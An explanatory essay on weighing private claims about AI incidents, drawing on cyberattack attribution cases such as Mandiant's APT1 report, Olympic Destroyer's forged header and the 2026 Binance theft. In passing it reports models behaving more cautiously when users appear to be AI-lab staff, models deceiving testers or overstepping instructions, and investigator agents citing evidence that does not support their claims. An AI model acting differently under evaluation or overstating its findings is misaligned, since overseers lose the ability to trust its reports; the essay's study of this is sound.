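# Weighing private claims about AI incidents, with lessons from cyberattack attribution

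## What is an AI incident claim, and who makes one?

An AI incident claim is a public statement that an AI system was involved in a harmful or unauthorised event, usually with an account of who or what caused it. It might come from a chatbot company that says criminals used its model to write malicious software, a security company that says hackers used an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to run an attack, or a research group that says a model deceived the people testing it. Readers can seldom check such claims because the organisation making them usually holds the evidence. That organisation often also has something to sell or a client to keep.

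Cybersecurity has had this problem for longer. Vendors, companies that sell security products or information about attackers, have published reports naming the governments behind cyberattacks for more than a decade. In 2013 the American vendor Mandiant blamed a unit of the Chinese army for seven years of computer espionage. The group in that report was an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled, long-running hacking group usually thought to work for a state. Enough time has passed to compare some of these reports with information that came out later, which isn't yet possible for most claims about AI.

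### A machine, a person or a sponsor

Attribution means judging who was responsible for an attack. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) uses an invented case to separate three meanings of the term. Someone takes remote control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. The attacker broke into Karen's machine from another one in Greece, operated by George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of the group, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service. Two weeks before the attack, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that something at a facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble, but they did not discuss hacking.

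An investigator can attribute this attack to a machine by following network addresses from San Francisco to Arkansas and, with luck, to Greece. Attributing it to George takes more evidence, since somebody else may have stolen his login. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case that any of Greece, China, the crime group or Russia is ultimately to blame. Choosing among them is partly a political and legal judgment, so examining Karen's hard drive won't settle it. How much an investigator needs to establish depends on the purpose. Identifying the machine is enough to block an attack, but sanctions require identifying a sponsor.

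Lin's real example is Mandiant's report, which covered all three levels. To identify the machines, Mandiant relied on indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as file fingerprints and server addresses, that let others check whether the same attacker reached them. Much of the traffic came from address blocks in Shanghai, and most of the attackers' remote sessions had the keyboard set to simplified Chinese. To identify the people, Mandiant pieced together several online personas, but it was much less sure of the real names behind them. It argued that the sponsor was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, because the unit had a similar mission and similar resources and was in the same part of Shanghai. Mandiant expressed high confidence, but conceded that some other well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers could have been doing the same work just outside the unit's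 gates. Other companies can search their own records for the server addresses, but those records won't show who ordered the attacks.

### Four claims in one: the Binance theft

Attribution is only one part of an incident claim. A statement of the form "this group used AI to carry out an unprecedented attack" contains at least four assertions, and each can be false while the others are true:

- the event happened;
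- the named actor did it;
- AI played the stated role;
- the event is as new or as grave as stated.

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on October 29, 2026 shows how differently the four can fare.

The theft almost certainly happened. Martin (2026) reported in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* that assets worth roughly $6.36 billion moved across 20 blockchains in about 20 minutes. Blockchains are public ledgers, so outside firms could follow the money without Binance's help. Binance also confirmed the loss and promised to cover it, and a company has little reason to invent a theft it will have to pay for.

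The evidence for how the attackers got in, however, is Binance's own, and its account changed within days. At first the company said the breach "may involve" one engineer's laptop. By the weekend it had found further points of entry, and its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attacker had destroyed tools and traces along the way (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). On November 3 Binance described a campaign that had begun in June. Such revisions are normal in an investigation and are no sign of bad faith, but anyone who formed a view on the first day based it on a much simpler story.

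On the question of who did it, two companies that trace cryptocurrency, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, blamed North Korean hackers within a day. TRM said it had "high confidence" and cited intelligence from "on and off-chain" sources, according to Matthews (2026), in *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*. Outsiders can retrace the on-chain part. The off-chain part is private. The FBI followed on October 31, and its statement carried no hedge at all: North Korea "was responsible for the theft", as quoted by Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The bureau named a hacking operation called TraderTraitor. In CISA's *TraderTraitor*, an earlier advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, the FBI and the Treasury, the agencies describe the hackers as a state-sponsored APT and list four names that the industry uses for them, among them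 Lazarus Group and APT38. (Someone who meets all of these names in different reports may be reading about one group.)

The FBI also published a list of the cryptocurrency addresses holding the stolen funds. Exchanges can use the list to block the money, but an address does not identify its owner, so in Lin's terms the list works at the level of the machine. The person is harder to identify. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers almost immediately, so people who think they are watching North Korea move the money are watching the launderers.

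North Korea denied everything, as it presumably would have whether or not it was responsible. The attribution still looks sound, because a police agency with its own powers of investigation agrees with companies that traced the money. But the agreement is a little less independent than it looks. TRM supported its judgment by citing the FBI's earlier finding that the same group had robbed another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. Resemblance to past thefts is good evidence only if investigators attributed those thefts correctly.

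The role of AI is the weakest of the four parts, largely because people meant different things by it. Talk of AI started before there was any evidence. On October 30, four days before Binance reported that any AI tool was involved, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, relayed a warning that the theft signalled a wave of AI attacks. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, conceded that there was no evidence of AI agents carrying out the attack, but inferred from its speed that the North Koreans were at least using AI to improve their methods. Speed is poor evidence for this, because ordinary scripts are fast too, though the North Koreans may well have been using AI. The blockchain security company Elliptic counted about 40,000 laundering transactions, with the funds moving to a new wallet every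 25 seconds, but its co-founder Tom Robinson still thought the likely explanation was automation under human oversight rather than an AI agent.

Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, told Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented this remark about hacking in general as the founder "blaming AI" for the Binance breach. Zhao returned to the subject at the Oxford Union, according to Ingham's *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (2026). AI is a more comfortable subject for him than Binance's own defences, because the company has just lost billions.

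Binance's report of November 3 is more specific, and it involves two AI tools that are easy to confuse. In June an employee who wanted a popular AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that engineers use to install software. AI's only role was as the product the employee wanted. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) nonetheless attributed the theft in its headline to "vibe coding", or having AI write one's software. Binance says it caught that intrusion and replaced the device, but that the hackers had already learned who worked on its wallet team. The break-in that led to the theft came in September, when a second engineer, interviewing for a fake job, downloaded an "assignment" containing malicious code.

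The other tool was Binance's own. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, reports that on October 20 the attacker used the second engineer's computer "plus an internal AI tool" to take control of two wallet developers' machines. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes Binance's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling". That phrase could describe an attacker who manipulated a model into giving them access, but it could equally describe one who used stolen access to a program that happened to include a model, which would be a far more ordinary event.

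In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that this tool was the only new part of the attack. The rest consisted of a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission, and "none of it required a model". Segal is a vendor too (Cybore makes a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls), and his argument reinterprets the facts Binance released without drawing on evidence from inside the company.

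So the claim about the hijacked tool is a single-source claim, meaning that all its evidence comes from one organisation, however many outlets repeat it. Futurism, Reuters, The Record and The Jerusalem Post all covered it, and all four depended on Binance. Corroborating it would require someone with independent evidence. Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, reported on November 24 that Binance has hired Mandiant and two other firms to review its security. They may provide corroboration, although Binance is their client.

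Incident databases do not necessarily help here. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) is an April entry in a monitor run by an international organisation of mostly rich countries. It classes a group of earlier thefts as an "AI incident", a label for harm that has already occurred, because a press article "explicitly mentions" attackers using AI. The summary is machine-written. Because the entry relies on that article, counting it as a second source would count the article twice.

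The Bybit theft was clearly grave, at about $1.5 billion. Its novelty is harder to judge. Binance called the campaign "sophisticated" and the approach to its engineer more deceptive than earlier ones, but Greig noted that the tactics resembled dozens of North Korean attacks over the previous five years. Segal called it the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI. That may be right, depending on what earlier victims chose to disclose.

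### What each claimant can see

Binance spoke as a victim and the FBI as a police agency. Three other kinds of organisation make claims about AI incidents, and each sees a different part of what happened.

A developer reporting misuse or misbehaviour of its own model can see what the user typed, how the model replied, which account was used and who paid for it. Once the user copies the output elsewhere, the developer usually can't see what happens to it. It may know that someone asked for malicious software, but not whether the software worked or on whom. Publishing such a case may earn the developer a reputation for vigilance, support for rules it favours and free publicity for its model's capabilities. It also risks blame, which gives the developer a reason to leave out details.

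A security company sees an attack from the victim's side. It can examine its customers' networks, samples of the malicious files and perhaps a server the attackers used. It normally does not have the attackers' conversations with a chatbot, so unless they left prompts or account keys behind, it has to infer the use of AI from the style of the code or the pace of the work. If an attack was planned with a chatbot, possibly nobody has both the developer's record of the conversation and the security company's evidence of the damage. The company's reports also help to sell its products.

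A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside a developer that tests its models or investigates its incidents. It can watch a model closely, under conditions it controls, but what else it sees depends on the scope, data and time the developer allows, and on any right to redact. These terms of access are unsettled, as Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a proposal that opens with a right to redact has already failed on safety. He also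 doubts that any number of documents is enough without access to staff. Evaluators gain standing from striking findings, but they may also need the developer's goodwill to get more work.

A model may also behave differently with evaluators than with other users. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator can therefore report a test accurately and still be wrong about how the model behaves with everyone else.

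### Where the comparison with cyberattacks holds, and where it breaks

Claims from all three claimants closely resemble cyberattack attributions. Few people see the evidence, they seldom release all of it, and most of them have money or reputation at stake. Readers can't see TRM's off-chain intelligence or a developer's unpublished account records, so in both cases they have to rely on the stated conclusion and degree of confidence.

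AI incidents are less like cyberattacks in the records they leave. Mandiant worked from fragments that intruders left behind, and Binance's investigators from whatever the attacker had failed to erase. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log every instruction and reply. It should therefore get basic facts wrong less often than a security vendor does, and the larger worry is what it chooses to publish. Outsiders also have a harder time investigating. A server address lets other victims look for the same intruder, but a conversation on a developer's servers may leave nothing for anyone else to find. (None of this applies to models that people download and run on their own machines, where the developer has no log.) Even a complete log may not show why a model acted as it did. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person they were talking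 to, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that in newer ones this is "no longer visible".

The comparison with cyberattack attribution is even weaker when the actor is the developer's own model. Attribution in Lin's sense begins once investigators suspect foul play, and he sets aside cases where a computer just does something it should not. A model that oversteps its instructions can fall into that excluded category, causing real damage that nobody intended. Investigators know which machine was involved from the start, but there may be no human perpetrator to find. Responsibility could lie with the user who set the task, the company that deployed the model or the developer that trained it. The closest case in Lin is his remark about loosely run organisations, where a subordinate does what he believes the leader wants and goes too far. Mandiant was reporting on someone else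 when it named a Chinese army unit, whereas a developer reporting on its own model keeps the logs, runs the investigation and may be the party at fault.

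## How does a security company decide who was behind an attack?

A security company often gets its first evidence from a victim who has called for help. Its analysts collect traces from the victim's machines, group the break-in with others that look like the work of the same people, connect that group to a place or to individuals, and then infer who sponsors it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) lists the usual evidence as malicious code, the servers that attackers control, and the attackers' working habits and choice of victims. Each step builds on the previous one, so a mistake in the grouping carries through to the conclusion about the sponsor.

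Mandiant publicly went through the whole sequence in its report on the Chinese army unit. The company released the report with 3,000 indicators of compromise on February 19, 2013 (Mcwhorter, *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, 2013). "APT1" was Mandiant's label for the hackers. Linking them to the army was a much bolder claim than the company had made three years earlier, when it wrote that there was "no way to determine the extent" of the Chinese government's involvement in such attacks.

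### Collecting traces and grouping break-ins

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) covers intrusions at 141 organisations in 20 industries, going back to 2006. From the victims' networks, investigators could recover malicious programs, the addresses those programs contacted and sometimes the commands the intruders typed. These traces are good evidence of what happened. Mandiant could tell, for example, that the intruders took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months.

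They are poorer evidence of whom the group was after, because a company sees only the victims it has access to. Mandiant's count of new victims rose each year, and it conceded in a footnote that the rise might reflect its own growth. An American security company will also presumably find mostly American victims, whoever the attacker is. Of the 141 victims, 115 were in the United States, yet Mandiant later used the group's preference for English-speaking targets to connect the group to an army unit that requires English.

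Mandiant defines a threat group by its people, not its methods, but investigators can't see the people. Two similar break-ins could be the work of one person, two colleagues, or strangers who happened to get into the same network. Mandiant therefore weighs each clue by how rare it is. HTRAN, a free program for relaying traffic, is too common to identify anyone. A custom-made backdoor (a hidden way back into a machine) that analysts have seen nowhere else counts for much more, though even that is "generally still not sufficient, on its own". Once enough clues accumulate, Mandiant assigns two break-ins to the same group "beyond a reasonable doubt".

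"Rare" here means rare among the cases Mandiant has seen. Mandiant had found two email-stealing programs, GETMAIL and MAPIGET, only in APT1's intrusions, but another group could have been using them on victims who called a different company. Mandiant also saw several other groups using programs that it credited to an APT1 developer. An analyst who relied on those programs alone would mistake separate groups for one, and would then treat everything known about one as evidence about the others.

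Analysts also use earlier groupings of attacks as evidence in new cases. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had hidden malicious code in software updates from the company SolarWinds. According to Rani and colleagues, analysts linked the campaign to APT29, a group they believe works for Russia, partly because the code and the long, quiet stay in victims' networks resembled APT29's earlier work. TRM similarly used the Bybit case as evidence when it blamed North Korea for the Binance theft.

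### From a group to a place and a name

Careful attackers rarely connect to a victim directly. APT1's operators went through "hop points", other people's computers that they had broken into and used as relays, so a victim's logs might show only an address in the United States. Mandiant watched some of these relays and, over the two years to January 2013, recorded 1,905 logins to them through Remote Desktop, a Microsoft program for operating a distant computer. The logins came from 832 addresses, of which 817 were Chinese and 788 belonged to four address blocks in Shanghai. Remote Desktop also automatically sends the user's keyboard layout, which was set to simplified Chinese in 1,849 of the sessions.

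These records establish that somebody was working through computers in Shanghai with Chinese settings, but that person could have been elsewhere and using those computers as relays. A hijacked Shanghai computer may well have a Chinese keyboard setting of its own, so the two clues are not fully independent. Mandiant's strong reply was that an impostor would have had to keep up the pretense for years without a single slip, even in places where victims were unlikely to look. One of the operators, known as DOTA, gave a Shanghai mobile number when opening a Gmail account and within seconds entered the code that Google sent to it, which would be hard to do from another country without an accomplice.

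Identifying individual hackers by name is harder. Mandiant's best case was a hacker who called himself UglyGorilla. In January 2004 he asked a professor on a Chinese military web forum whether China had "cyber troops". In October 2004 somebody used the email address from his forum account to register a web domain that APT1 later used in its attacks. The address also appeared in a leaked list of users of a hacking site, where its owner had signed up from one of the Shanghai address blocks. This evidence solidly ties the online identity to APT1. The evidence for his real name, Wang Dong, is weaker. It came from the profile of an "uglygorilla" who had uploaded a bulk-email program to a developers' site in 2006, and people can share a nickname or type anything into a profile. For a third hacker, SuperHard, Mandiant found the name Mei Qiang and a probable birth year of 1982, but several people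 online fitted both.

### From Shanghai to Unit 61398

To identify the sponsor, Mandiant compared what it had seen of APT1 with public information about Unit 61398. The unit recruited people with computer skills and good English. Its headquarters were in Pudong, the district of Shanghai that two of the four address blocks appeared to serve. An internal memo from the state-owned company China Telecom, which Mandiant found online, recommended giving the unit fibre-optic connections on special terms because national defence was important. The victims' industries included four of the seven that China's five-year plan had identified as strategic. Mandiant concluded that there were "only two possibilities", that APT1 was the unit itself or that it was a similar organisation operating outside the unit's gates.

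The security analyst Jeffrey Carr objected to that "only two" in *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws* (2013). He did not doubt that China spied on a massive scale, but he complained that Mandiant had not ruled out anybody else. He wanted it to use analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure taught at the CIA. Analysts list all the plausible explanations, check every piece of evidence against each one, discard evidence that fits them all equally well, and then try to disprove the explanations instead of confirming their favourite.

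Much of Mandiant's comparison would have to be discarded, because several countries' intelligence services would also have money, English and an interest in valuable technology. Even the location is weaker evidence than it looks because, as one of Carr's readers pointed out, the Chinese army has some kind of intelligence outpost in nearly every major city, so hackers in any of them would be near one. The most serious alternative suspects were probably other Chinese organisations, such as the Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency. Mandiant argued that a government that watches the internet so closely could hardly have missed an operation of this size. That is reasonable, but it would be equally true if a ministry or a contractor had run the operation.

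Analysts also disagreed about APT1's size. Mandiant estimated that the group ran more than 1,000 servers and inferred that it had dozens, probably hundreds, of operators. The Internet Governance Project (2013), a group that studies internet policy, thought 20 to 30 people could have set up and run the same infrastructure, though it agreed that some part of the Chinese government had ordered or approved the work.

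Carr softened his criticism a little after three Mandiant executives told him on a call that they had considered some alternatives before publishing. *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report* (2013) gives them some credit for this, then lists geographical mistakes. Mandiant had called Hebei, a province about 600 miles away, a borough of Shanghai. It had placed a company linked to one of the hackers' email addresses "across the river" from the unit, when the distance was 33 kilometres. It had also estimated from the floor area of a 12-storey building that about 2,000 people worked there, but Carr said the building was the unit's pre-school. (Mandiant had listed a kindergarten as a separate facility.) These objections don't affect the login records, but they weaken the argument from location, which Mandiant needed to link hackers in Shanghai to one particular army unit.

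Better support came in May 2014, when a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five men as officers of Unit 61398. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts and six victims, including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa. One of the men was Wang Dong, the name Mandiant had linked to UglyGorilla. The FBI ran the investigation, and the charges include details Mandiant could hardly have got from victims' machines. Prosecutors alleged that the unit had assigned one officer to do programming work for a state-owned company, which included building a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries.

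The indictment is only an accusation, as the department pointed out, and outsiders can't tell how much of the FBI's investigation began with Mandiant's leads. Still, it makes the link to Unit 61398 considerably more believable. It gives less support to Mandiant's estimates of scale, since it concerns five men and six victims. It also doesn't answer Carr's objection to the method, because analysts who don't consider other explanations may reach the right answer but have no good way of knowing when they are wrong.

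### Olympic Destroyer and the forged clue

Unlike APT1's operators, who were careless about hiding, the people who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, planted false flags, evidence meant to incriminate somebody else. On February 9, shortly before the opening ceremony, malware knocked out display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Games' website, so visitors could not print their tickets. It also disabled the lifts at one ski resort. The program, which researchers called Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords to spread from machine to machine and then wiped files on shared drives.

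Within weeks, researchers had found clues pointing to three countries. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reviewed most of the theories under the heading "Attribution hell". Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, also compared the code with that of known groups, as did Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*.

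| Who | Where the clue led | The clue | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intezer, an Israeli security company | China | An 18.5% code match with a tool of the Chinese group APT3 | Cisco Talos put the overlap down to Mimikatz, a free password-stealing program |
| Recorded Future | China and North Korea | Small overlaps with several groups | Too slight to identify anyone, so the company named nobody |
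| Cisco Talos | No single country | Methods like those of two earlier destructive programs, NotPetya and BadRabbit, and a file name like ones from a theft blamed on North Korea's Lazarus group | The methods were public and the file name was easy to imitate |
| CrowdStrike, an American security company | Russia, indirectly | The Russian group Fancy Bear had been stealing passwords in international sport in late 2017 | The company's own head of intelligence said no evidence connected Fancy Bear to the attack |
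| The Washington Post | Russia | Two unnamed US officials | Readers had nothing to check |

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had more evidence than most because a hotel in Pyeongchang had given it access to an infected server. Its software found a clue that looked decisive. Microsoft's tools for building Windows programs write a small, undocumented record into each file, listing which versions of the tools made which parts. Analysts call this record the Rich header, and it can serve as a fingerprint of the programmer's set-up. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one in known Lazarus malware and matched nothing else in Kaspersky's collection.

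Some of the researchers doubted it, because the rest of the program didn't look like Lazarus's work. Lazarus protected its hidden components with passwords of more than 30 characters, while this attacker had used "123". So Kaspersky checked whether the header matched the program. According to the header, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's toolkit. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that version was current, and its start-up code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. When the researchers built equivalent code with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. Somebody had copied the Lazarus header into this program.

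A second copy of the wiper supported this. Its timestamp placed it almost two hours after the attack on the resort hotels began, it no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting machines down, and its Rich header was genuine. Kaspersky's guess was that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgot to add the fake. (Timestamps can be forged too, and Kaspersky hedged on this one.)

The forgery proves that somebody wanted to implicate Lazarus, but not who. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus might have framed itself and thought it unlikely. In a press release, *The Olympic False Flag*, the company called the attribution "still an open question", but noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a web host previously linked to Sofacy, another name for Fancy Bear. Anyone with bitcoin could rent both, and Kaspersky raised the possibility that somebody was framing Sofacy as well.

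On October 19, 2020, the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and Britain blamed Russia, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a NATO-affiliated centre's guide to cyber law. If the charges are right, the Post's unnamed officials had identified the culprit within weeks, on evidence they didn't show, while the published code comparisons led mostly to China and North Korea. Cisco Talos had in effect allowed for this in 2018, when it wrote that the available evidence was contradictory without help from "traditional intelligence capacities". The officials' account could not be fully checked either. They claimed that the GRU had used North Korean internet addresses as cover, but researchers told CyberScoop that they were unfamiliar with any evidence of that.

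Matching code is imperfect evidence because programmers reuse free tools and groups borrow from one another. Forgery makes it much weaker. A match helps to identify a suspect only if it is more likely to appear when the suspect is guilty than when somebody else is. Once attackers know that analysts search for matches, they can plant one that points to another group, and they have the most reason to copy the clues that analysts trust most. Kaspersky avoided being fooled only because the forger copied the header without making the rest of the file consistent with it, a mistake that the next forger can avoid.

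By contrast, faking the APT1 logins would have meant keeping up a pretence through 1,905 sessions that the operators had no reason to think anyone was recording. But publishing such evidence removes this advantage. Mandiant expected the hackers to change their techniques after reading its report, and anyone who wants to imitate them can download the same 3,000 indicators that defenders use. Cisco Talos warned that a mistaken accusation can also help the real attacker, who can cite it when denying involvement.

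### What "high confidence" means

A vendor that reports "high confidence" means that its analysts consider the evidence strong and the alternatives unlikely. The phrase does not stand for a particular probability. Intelligence agencies have written standards for such words, but vendors share no scale, so one company's "high" may be another's "moderate". A company can also be inconsistent within a single report. In its 2013 report, Mandiant described APT1 as "likely government-sponsored" in the summary, as "believed to be" the army unit in the key findings, and by the end wrote "we conclude that PLA Unit 61398 is APT1".

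Readers also need to know which judgment a stated confidence level applies to. Rascagnères and Mercer (2018), in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, expressed "moderate confidence" that they had found the malware used in the attack, which is separate from knowing who wrote it. A Kaspersky researcher told Dark Reading, in *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*, that the company had "100% confidence" in its finding about the forged header. The "100% match" with Lazarus, by contrast, measured how similar two headers were. It was correct, but it did not show who had carried out the attack.

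Confidence numbers don't help much unless everyone uses them in the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this problem among AI agents in *APTInvestBench*. They reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports on APT groups, hid the traces among 16.4 million log records, and had agents write reports that cited specific records and gave a confidence for each claim. When the researchers removed claims with a confidence below 0.9, GPT-6 Astra's reports kept 99.3% of their properly supported findings, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kept only 46.4%.

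### The gap between the record and the claim

APTInvestBench mainly tested whether the agents' reports were supported by evidence. The researchers had built the attacks themselves, so they knew which records were enough to prove each of the attacker's actions, which nobody knows in a real investigation. They ran eleven models on ten of the attacks. On average, the agents retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the available logs could prove, but the citations in their reports supported only 25.0%, so the agents often left out proof they had found.

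Missing logs limit what any investigator, human or not, can prove. In the main study, the full set of logs contained enough evidence to prove 97.3% of the attackers' actions, but the network logs alone contained enough for only 37.3%.

A real citation can also support less than the report claims. One agent reported that malware was contacting its server every ten minutes, but cited two connections almost 75 minutes apart. Another found a command that contacted an internal address and called it server-side request forgery, a specific kind of attack that the record did not establish. In a third case, the records showed that somebody had created a scheduled task, but not that it ever ran. Wang and colleagues reviewed 17 reports that mentioned a particular action, and found a specific unsupported detail in five. They could not settle another eight.

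Those 17 reports all came from one model, MiniMax-M3, and other models may overreach less. In one investigation the researchers traced in detail, GPT-6 Astra listed the attacker's method of entry as a hypothesis because the records did not prove it. The benchmark also uses generated logs and doesn't require agents to name a government, so its error rates don't apply to human analysts at a security company. But human analysts make the same mistake, and naming a sponsor takes more steps of inference than working out how often a program connects to a server.

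Mandiant's report, for example, noted that DOTA often used the password "2j3c1k". The Chinese army divides its organisations into bureaus, divisions and sections, whose Chinese names begin with the sounds "j", "c" and "k", so Mandiant thought it "likely" that the password stood for 2nd Bureau, 3rd Division, 1st Section. The 2nd Bureau is Unit 61398. This reading may well be correct, but Mandiant had observed only that DOTA used the password. Later in the sentence containing "likely", Mandiant described the password as "demonstrating" that the people who used such patterns worked together and identified with the bureau.

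## How often have vendors' attributions turned out right?

Nobody appears to have published an accuracy rate for vendors' attributions. Several studies contain figures that could be mistaken for one, including a label accuracy of 96.43%, but they measure other things. The other evidence comes from a few cases in which later findings supported or undermined a vendor's claim. These cases are good evidence of which parts of a claim can fail, though very poor evidence of how often that happens.

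### Why the rate is hard to compute

Calculating how often vendors' attributions were right would require a list of attributions and the truth about each one, which seldom comes out. Governments deny hacking, and their officers usually stay in their own country, where no foreign court can try them. Researchers would have to settle for a substitute for the truth, such as criminal charges or a statement from an intelligence agency.

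That substitute would probably make vendors look too good. Suppose a vendor publishes 100 attributions and 70 are right. Prosecutors later bring charges in 10 of the 70, but in none of the 30 wrong ones, for lack of evidence. Anyone counting the settled cases would find ten successes out of ten, even if only 40 of the 100 had been right. Most mistaken attributions stay unsettled unless investigators charge somebody else.

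Public attributions are also an unrepresentative sample of attacks. *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* gives several reasons: victims often keep quiet, security companies see mainly their own customers' networks, and most of these companies are Western and rarely expose Western operations. Governments also choose which findings to publish. In EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which a European research consortium compiles from public sources, the largest share of attributions comes from the United States, and most point to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. An accuracy rate computed from such cases would be weak evidence of how accurately vendors attribute attacks by anyone else.

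Charges may also rest partly on the vendor's own work, so prosecutors can repeat a vendor's mistake. Vendors give investigators copies of malware and hard drives, and a vendor's work may have contributed to the charges against the APT1 officers.

Even counting how often two organisations agree is hard, because they use different names for the same hackers. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (2025), a study of these names, traces one mix-up to "Grizzly Steppe", the US government's name for an operation that involved two Russian groups, APT28 and APT29. One database listed it as an alias of APT29, and that single entry joined two otherwise separate clusters of names. A researcher who relied on the merged list would count a vendor's attribution as correct even if it blamed the wrong one of the two groups.

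### The Democratic National Committee, 2016

Grizzly Steppe included the break-in at the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party. The DNC called in CrowdStrike on April 30, 2016. Rich reports in *The U.S. Leans on Private Firms to Expose Foreign Hackers* that the company identified two Russian state-sponsored groups in the network within a day. CrowdStrike published its findings on June 14. Cozy Bear, its name for APT29, had been inside since the summer of 2015, and Fancy Bear, or APT28, had broken in separately in April 2016.

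CrowdStrike (2020) has kept that post online along with its later replies to critics. The company already knew both groups from attacks on other customers. Its security chief, Shawn Henry, told Congress that it had "a high degree of confidence" that Russia was responsible, based on the intruders' tools, how they moved around the network and what data they were after. Like TRM's case against North Korea over Binance, this attribution was based on resemblance to earlier attacks.

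The day after the post appeared, someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed credit for the breach and published what he said were DNC documents. CrowdStrike stood by its findings. In October 2016 the US government said it was confident that Russia had directed the thefts, and on July 13, 2018 a grand jury indicted twelve officers of Russia's GRU. Prosecutors alleged that GRU officers had also invented Guccifer 2.0.

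The charges support the Fancy Bear half of CrowdStrike's attribution but don't cover Cozy Bear. The best independent support for the Cozy Bear half is older. In September 2015, seven months before CrowdStrike got involved, an FBI agent called the DNC's IT contractor about suspicious activity and mentioned "the Dukes", an industry name for Russian government hackers. The contractor later testified that the FBI was already blaming Russia. The FBI can't have based that on CrowdStrike's work at the DNC, although earlier vendor reports on the Dukes may have influenced it.

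The government's evidence on Fancy Bear is less independent. With the DNC's permission, CrowdStrike shared material with the FBI until December 2016, including copies of hard drives. The US government later gave the same dates for the break-ins as CrowdStrike, summer 2015 and spring 2016, and may have copied them. But the indictment also named individual officers and their units, which investigators could hardly have learned from the DNC's disks. On the whole, the attribution has held up very well.

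CrowdStrike had weaker evidence that the intruders took anything. It had no sensor in place to see data leave the network, and Henry testified that it had "indicators" of theft but no "concrete evidence". His admission did not concern the intruders' identity. CrowdStrike also seems to have been right to infer that data was stolen. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, reported that officers of the GRU's Unit 26165 had stolen thousands of documents from the DNC and the party's congressional campaign committee.

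The June post may have made the clean-up sound more complete than it was. CrowdStrike finished removing the intruders on June 13, but in September the GRU copied about 300 gigabytes from a DNC cloud account. CrowdStrike later said it knew of no further breaches, but that statement covers only machines running its software.

### Sony Pictures, 2014

In the Sony case, a vendor and the government named different culprits. In November 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped computers at Sony Pictures and leaked its emails and unreleased films. On December 19 the FBI blamed North Korea. It cited overlapping internet addresses, similarities to malware it had previously linked to the country, and a resemblance to a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. All of this evidence was based on resemblance, and the FBI published little that outsiders could check.

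Norse, a small American vendor that was not working for Sony, suggested that an insider was responsible instead. Its researchers searched the leaked personnel files for people with a grievance and the skills to act on it, and arrived at six suspects, including a technically skilled employee who had lost her job that May. Norse presented the theory to the FBI at the end of December, but the bureau did not change its conclusion.

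According to Rich, credible companies offered competing explanations for weeks, which made it harder to hold North Korea accountable, though he thinks they genuinely disagreed. CrowdStrike backed the FBI, so the same incident would count as a failure for one vendor and a success for another.

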